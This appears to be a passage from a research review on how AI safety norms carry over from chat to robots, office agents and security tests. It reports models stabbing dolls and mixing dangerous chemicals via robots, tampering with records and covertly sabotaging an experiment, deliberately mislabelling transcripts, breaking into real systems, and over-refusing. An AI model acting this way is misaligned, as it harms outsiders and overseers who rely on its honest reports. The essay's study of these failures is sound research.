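- Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGen-LLM*, report that models trained on robot-planning problems with safety constraints produced safer plans for new problems. However, the new problems came from the same four domains as the training, such as stacking blocks and loading a ferry.

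### Refusing in text and complying with a robot

Commercial models can behave very differently when the same request comes in an unfamiliar form. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) tested seven advanced models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on a set of five dangerous requests called RoboHarm. One request is to put a can, which contains compressed air, on a burner. The others involve a screwdriver and a toaster, a battery pack and a pot of water, two cleaning products that are dangerous to mix, and a knife beside a baby doll.

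Developers mostly train models to refuse in chat and on computer tasks, so moving a robot's arms is a large change of medium. Sun and colleagues kept the models and the dangers the same and varied how the models responded.

| How the model responded | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Text instructions for a user | 73% |
| A text plan, after being told it controls a robot | 84% |
| Computer code for a simulated robot | 25% |
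| Moving a simulated robot's grippers, using camera images | 19% |
| The same, with a written list of the objects | 18% |
| Setting the angles of the simulated robot's joints | 19% |

The results on a physical robot were similar. Six of the models refused 18% of 612 trials in which they controlled the grippers. Three of them also set joint angles, and refused 41% of 252 such trials, compared with 31% in simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, refused every text request but none of its trials on the physical robot.

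The transcripts show several reasons for this, which Sun and colleagues sort into four types:

- **Perceptual uncertainty.** The model is unsure what an object is, and its decision depends on that doubt. Of 69 refusals to stab the doll that came before the robot moved, 35 rested on the possibility that it was a real baby.
- **Perception failure.** The model mistakes the object for something else. GPT-6 Sol never recognized the doll, and at times described it as a bag. This was the most common type.
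- **Reasoning failure.** The model identifies the object but doesn't work out what will happen. Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on both cleaning products in 21 of 22 gripper trials, and tried to mix them in 18 of those 21.
- **Alignment failure.** The model understands both the object and the action but does not treat the action as wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol recognized the doll for what it was on three occasions and still stabbed it.

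In Perkins and Salomon's terms, perception and reasoning failures are failures to detect that a norm applies, while alignment failures are failures to elect to follow it. The problem seems to be mostly one of detection. The models did not mention pressure, explosion or flammability in any of the 174 compliant runs with the burner, although the same models cited these dangers in text.

Failure to recognize objects doesn't fully explain the unsafe behaviour, however. When told what the objects were and asked for a plan in text, the models refused 172 of 210 requests involving the burner, the toaster and the battery pack. Given the same list of objects while controlling the simulated robot's grippers, they refused none of these requests. The models could recognize the danger but did not use that ability when controlling the robot. Perhaps moving the arm kept them from considering the consequences,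 or perhaps they had learned to check for harm mainly in situations that resemble a conversation. Kutasov and colleagues gave a similar explanation for Claude's misconduct in email accounts.

Controlling a robot can also make models more cautious. When a user asked in text how to stab the doll, Anthropic's two models never refused. On the real robot, the two Sol models never refused to stab it, but the other four models, including both of Anthropic's, refused 70 of 78 times. It is debatable whether they should have, since stabbing a doll hurts nobody. Refusal counts as the right answer to all five requests, so a model that refused to move at all would get a perfect score.

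Sun and colleagues tested only five requests, each in one wording, so the percentages could have been considerably different if they had chosen other dangers. It is also impossible to calculate a transfer ratio without knowing how often the models refused before their safety training. If they had refused nothing, the ratio for the gripper trials would be 19 / 73, or 0.26. If they had already refused 10% of text requests and 15% of robot requests, it would be 4 / 63, or 0.06. Sun and colleagues also did not compare the models' skill in text with their skill at controlling the robot, so the results show that refusals carried over badly, but not that they carried over worse than a skill would.

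### Fraud and false labels in simulated offices

Simulated office work shows in more detail what models do after they notice a problem. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports four case studies by researchers at Anthropic and other organizations. They used an AI auditor to simulate the people and tools in each workplace, and ran most scenarios 20 times with each of about a dozen models.

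In a case close to the accountant's, an agent works on the laptop of Marcus, who is closing his company and has paid himself $35,000 as a "consulting fee". Marcus asks the agent to send investors a figure that the company's lawyer has not approved, and later to tidy up the record of the payment. Like the department head who talks about reallocating hours, he never uses the word "fraud". In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did both, replacing the payment with a vague entry. It refused only when Marcus asked it to rewrite board minutes to show that the board had approved the fee.

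GPT-5.5 tampered with records in 13 of 20 runs. In another run, it recognized that a figure would mislead investors and refused to send it. In yet another, it sent the figure, found stronger evidence of fraud, then warned the investors from Marcus's laptop after he had told it to stop. So the same model could miss the problem, refuse or overreact in almost the same situation. Other models tampered with records in anywhere from 0 to 20 runs.

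Lynch and colleagues conclude that models generally helped with harmful requests because they failed to notice the harm. In the other cases, the models objected to something and acted without permission instead of openly refusing. In a simulated AI laboratory, for example, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment and interfered with it in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret.

Skill and conduct separate most clearly in a test where models had to label transcripts of another model's behaviour. In each transcript, the other model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When told that developers would use this label to train future models not to refuse, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When told that developers would instead discourage compliance, it gave the wrong label 3.3% of the time. The transcripts were identical,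 so the model clearly had the skill to label them, but it often gave a false answer because it expected the true one to do harm.

This was partly a conflict between being accurate and protecting ethical refusals. A stricter definition of "non-compliant" greatly reduced the errors. Giving the models an explicit option to decline also helped, but several Claude models still sometimes chose the false label.

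These results show what can go wrong but are poor estimates of how often it does, because Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced misconduct and adjusted them while testing particular models. For the labelling task, they also chose transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to treat as important, so the much lower error rates of other companies' models don't prove that those models are more honest.

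### Real systems mistaken for an exercise

In the most serious cases, models caused harm in the real world. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models entered outside organizations' computer systems during security tests. The models had instructions to break into a fictional target and had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet.

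The models' skills carried over to the real internet well enough for them to work there for hours and get into real systems, but their norms against harming outsiders often did not carry over. Barnett and Ceci's functional context is relevant because the models treated a real situation as an exercise. This reverses the example of the accountant, who practises in an exercise and then faces a real request.

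Anthropic investigated whether the models had failed to notice that the systems were real or had noticed and continued anyway. For Claude Mythos 5, it found some of both. When other copies of the model saw each piece of evidence separately, they judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly acknowledged in its written reasoning that the evidence came from real systems only about 1% of the time. It could recognize the evidence but tended to explain it away, which fits Rest's idea that motivation can affect what someone notices.

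The investigators then replayed one decision with stronger evidence that the systems were real. The model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went on with the harmful plan about 45% of the time, the same rate as before. It abandoned that plan only when an unambiguous statement said the systems were real, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated alternative.

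Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, wrote that its target was a real company but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. It continued to interact with the company's system in about 69% of replays. That share fell to 23% when the investigators added a notice that access was forbidden, and to zero when they directly instructed the model not to interact with the system.

Reminding Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch worked well, but the effect wore off quickly. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before the decision, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. An instruction to an agent in the middle of a long task can lose much of its effect within a few steps, whereas the usual worry about ethics courses for people is that they fade over months.

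These incidents can't show how often norms fail to transfer. Anthropic found three of them in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts and the fourth while gathering transcripts for an outside evaluator. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe, but such an incident requires internet access, and only about 9.2 million of those transcripts showed possible signs of it. The models in the four incidents had also been told to carry out an attack, so misleading instructions caused part of the failure.

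Later models behaved more safely in simulated versions of the security test. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 is the most capable of the three, so greater skill does not have to come with worse conduct. But Anthropic changed the training between these models, so the results don't show that greater skill leads to better conduct.

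### When models suspect a test

All of these simulated tests are less informative if models behave differently when they suspect that a situation isn't real. People usually behave better when they are observed, a case of the difference between maximum and typical performance, and some evidence suggests that models do too. Lynch and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers suppressed the parts of Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity that represent being tested. The model's blackmail rate in the original scenario then rose from 0% to about 7%.

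If that effect is common, norms transfer less well than they appear to in tests. Sun and colleagues make this point about their robots, whose refusal rates were already low.

The security tests suggest the opposite. In Anthropic's simulated versions, in every run with severe harm, the model had written that the situation was fake in some way. Such a suspicion can give a model a reason to behave well, if it concludes that someone is checking its conduct, or a reason to stop worrying about victims, if it concludes that nobody there is real. The simulated environments really were fake, so it is also hard to say how much blame the newer models deserve for acting on that belief.

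A model's suspicion that it is being tested sometimes makes no clear difference to its behaviour. In 12 of its 20 runs in the simulated laboratory, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs (58%) and in 4 of the other 8 (50%), but the runs are too few to tell whether the rates differ. Written reasoning is also an incomplete guide to what a model suspects, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

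An agent's suspicion that it is being tested affects comparisons between norms and skills more than it affects tests of skill alone. An agent that reconciles a hospital's accounts correctly in a simulation has the skill, whether or not it believes the hospital is real. If it declines to hide an overspend there, that is much weaker evidence of honesty, because it may have declined only because it suspected a test. Researchers could estimate the size of this effect by giving the same agent the same accounts in three versions, one with convincing signs of a real hospital, one with obvious signs of a simulation and one with a notice that auditors will review its work. If its bookkeeping were equally accurate in all three but its honesty varied, the simulated test would be a fair measure of the skill but not of the norm.
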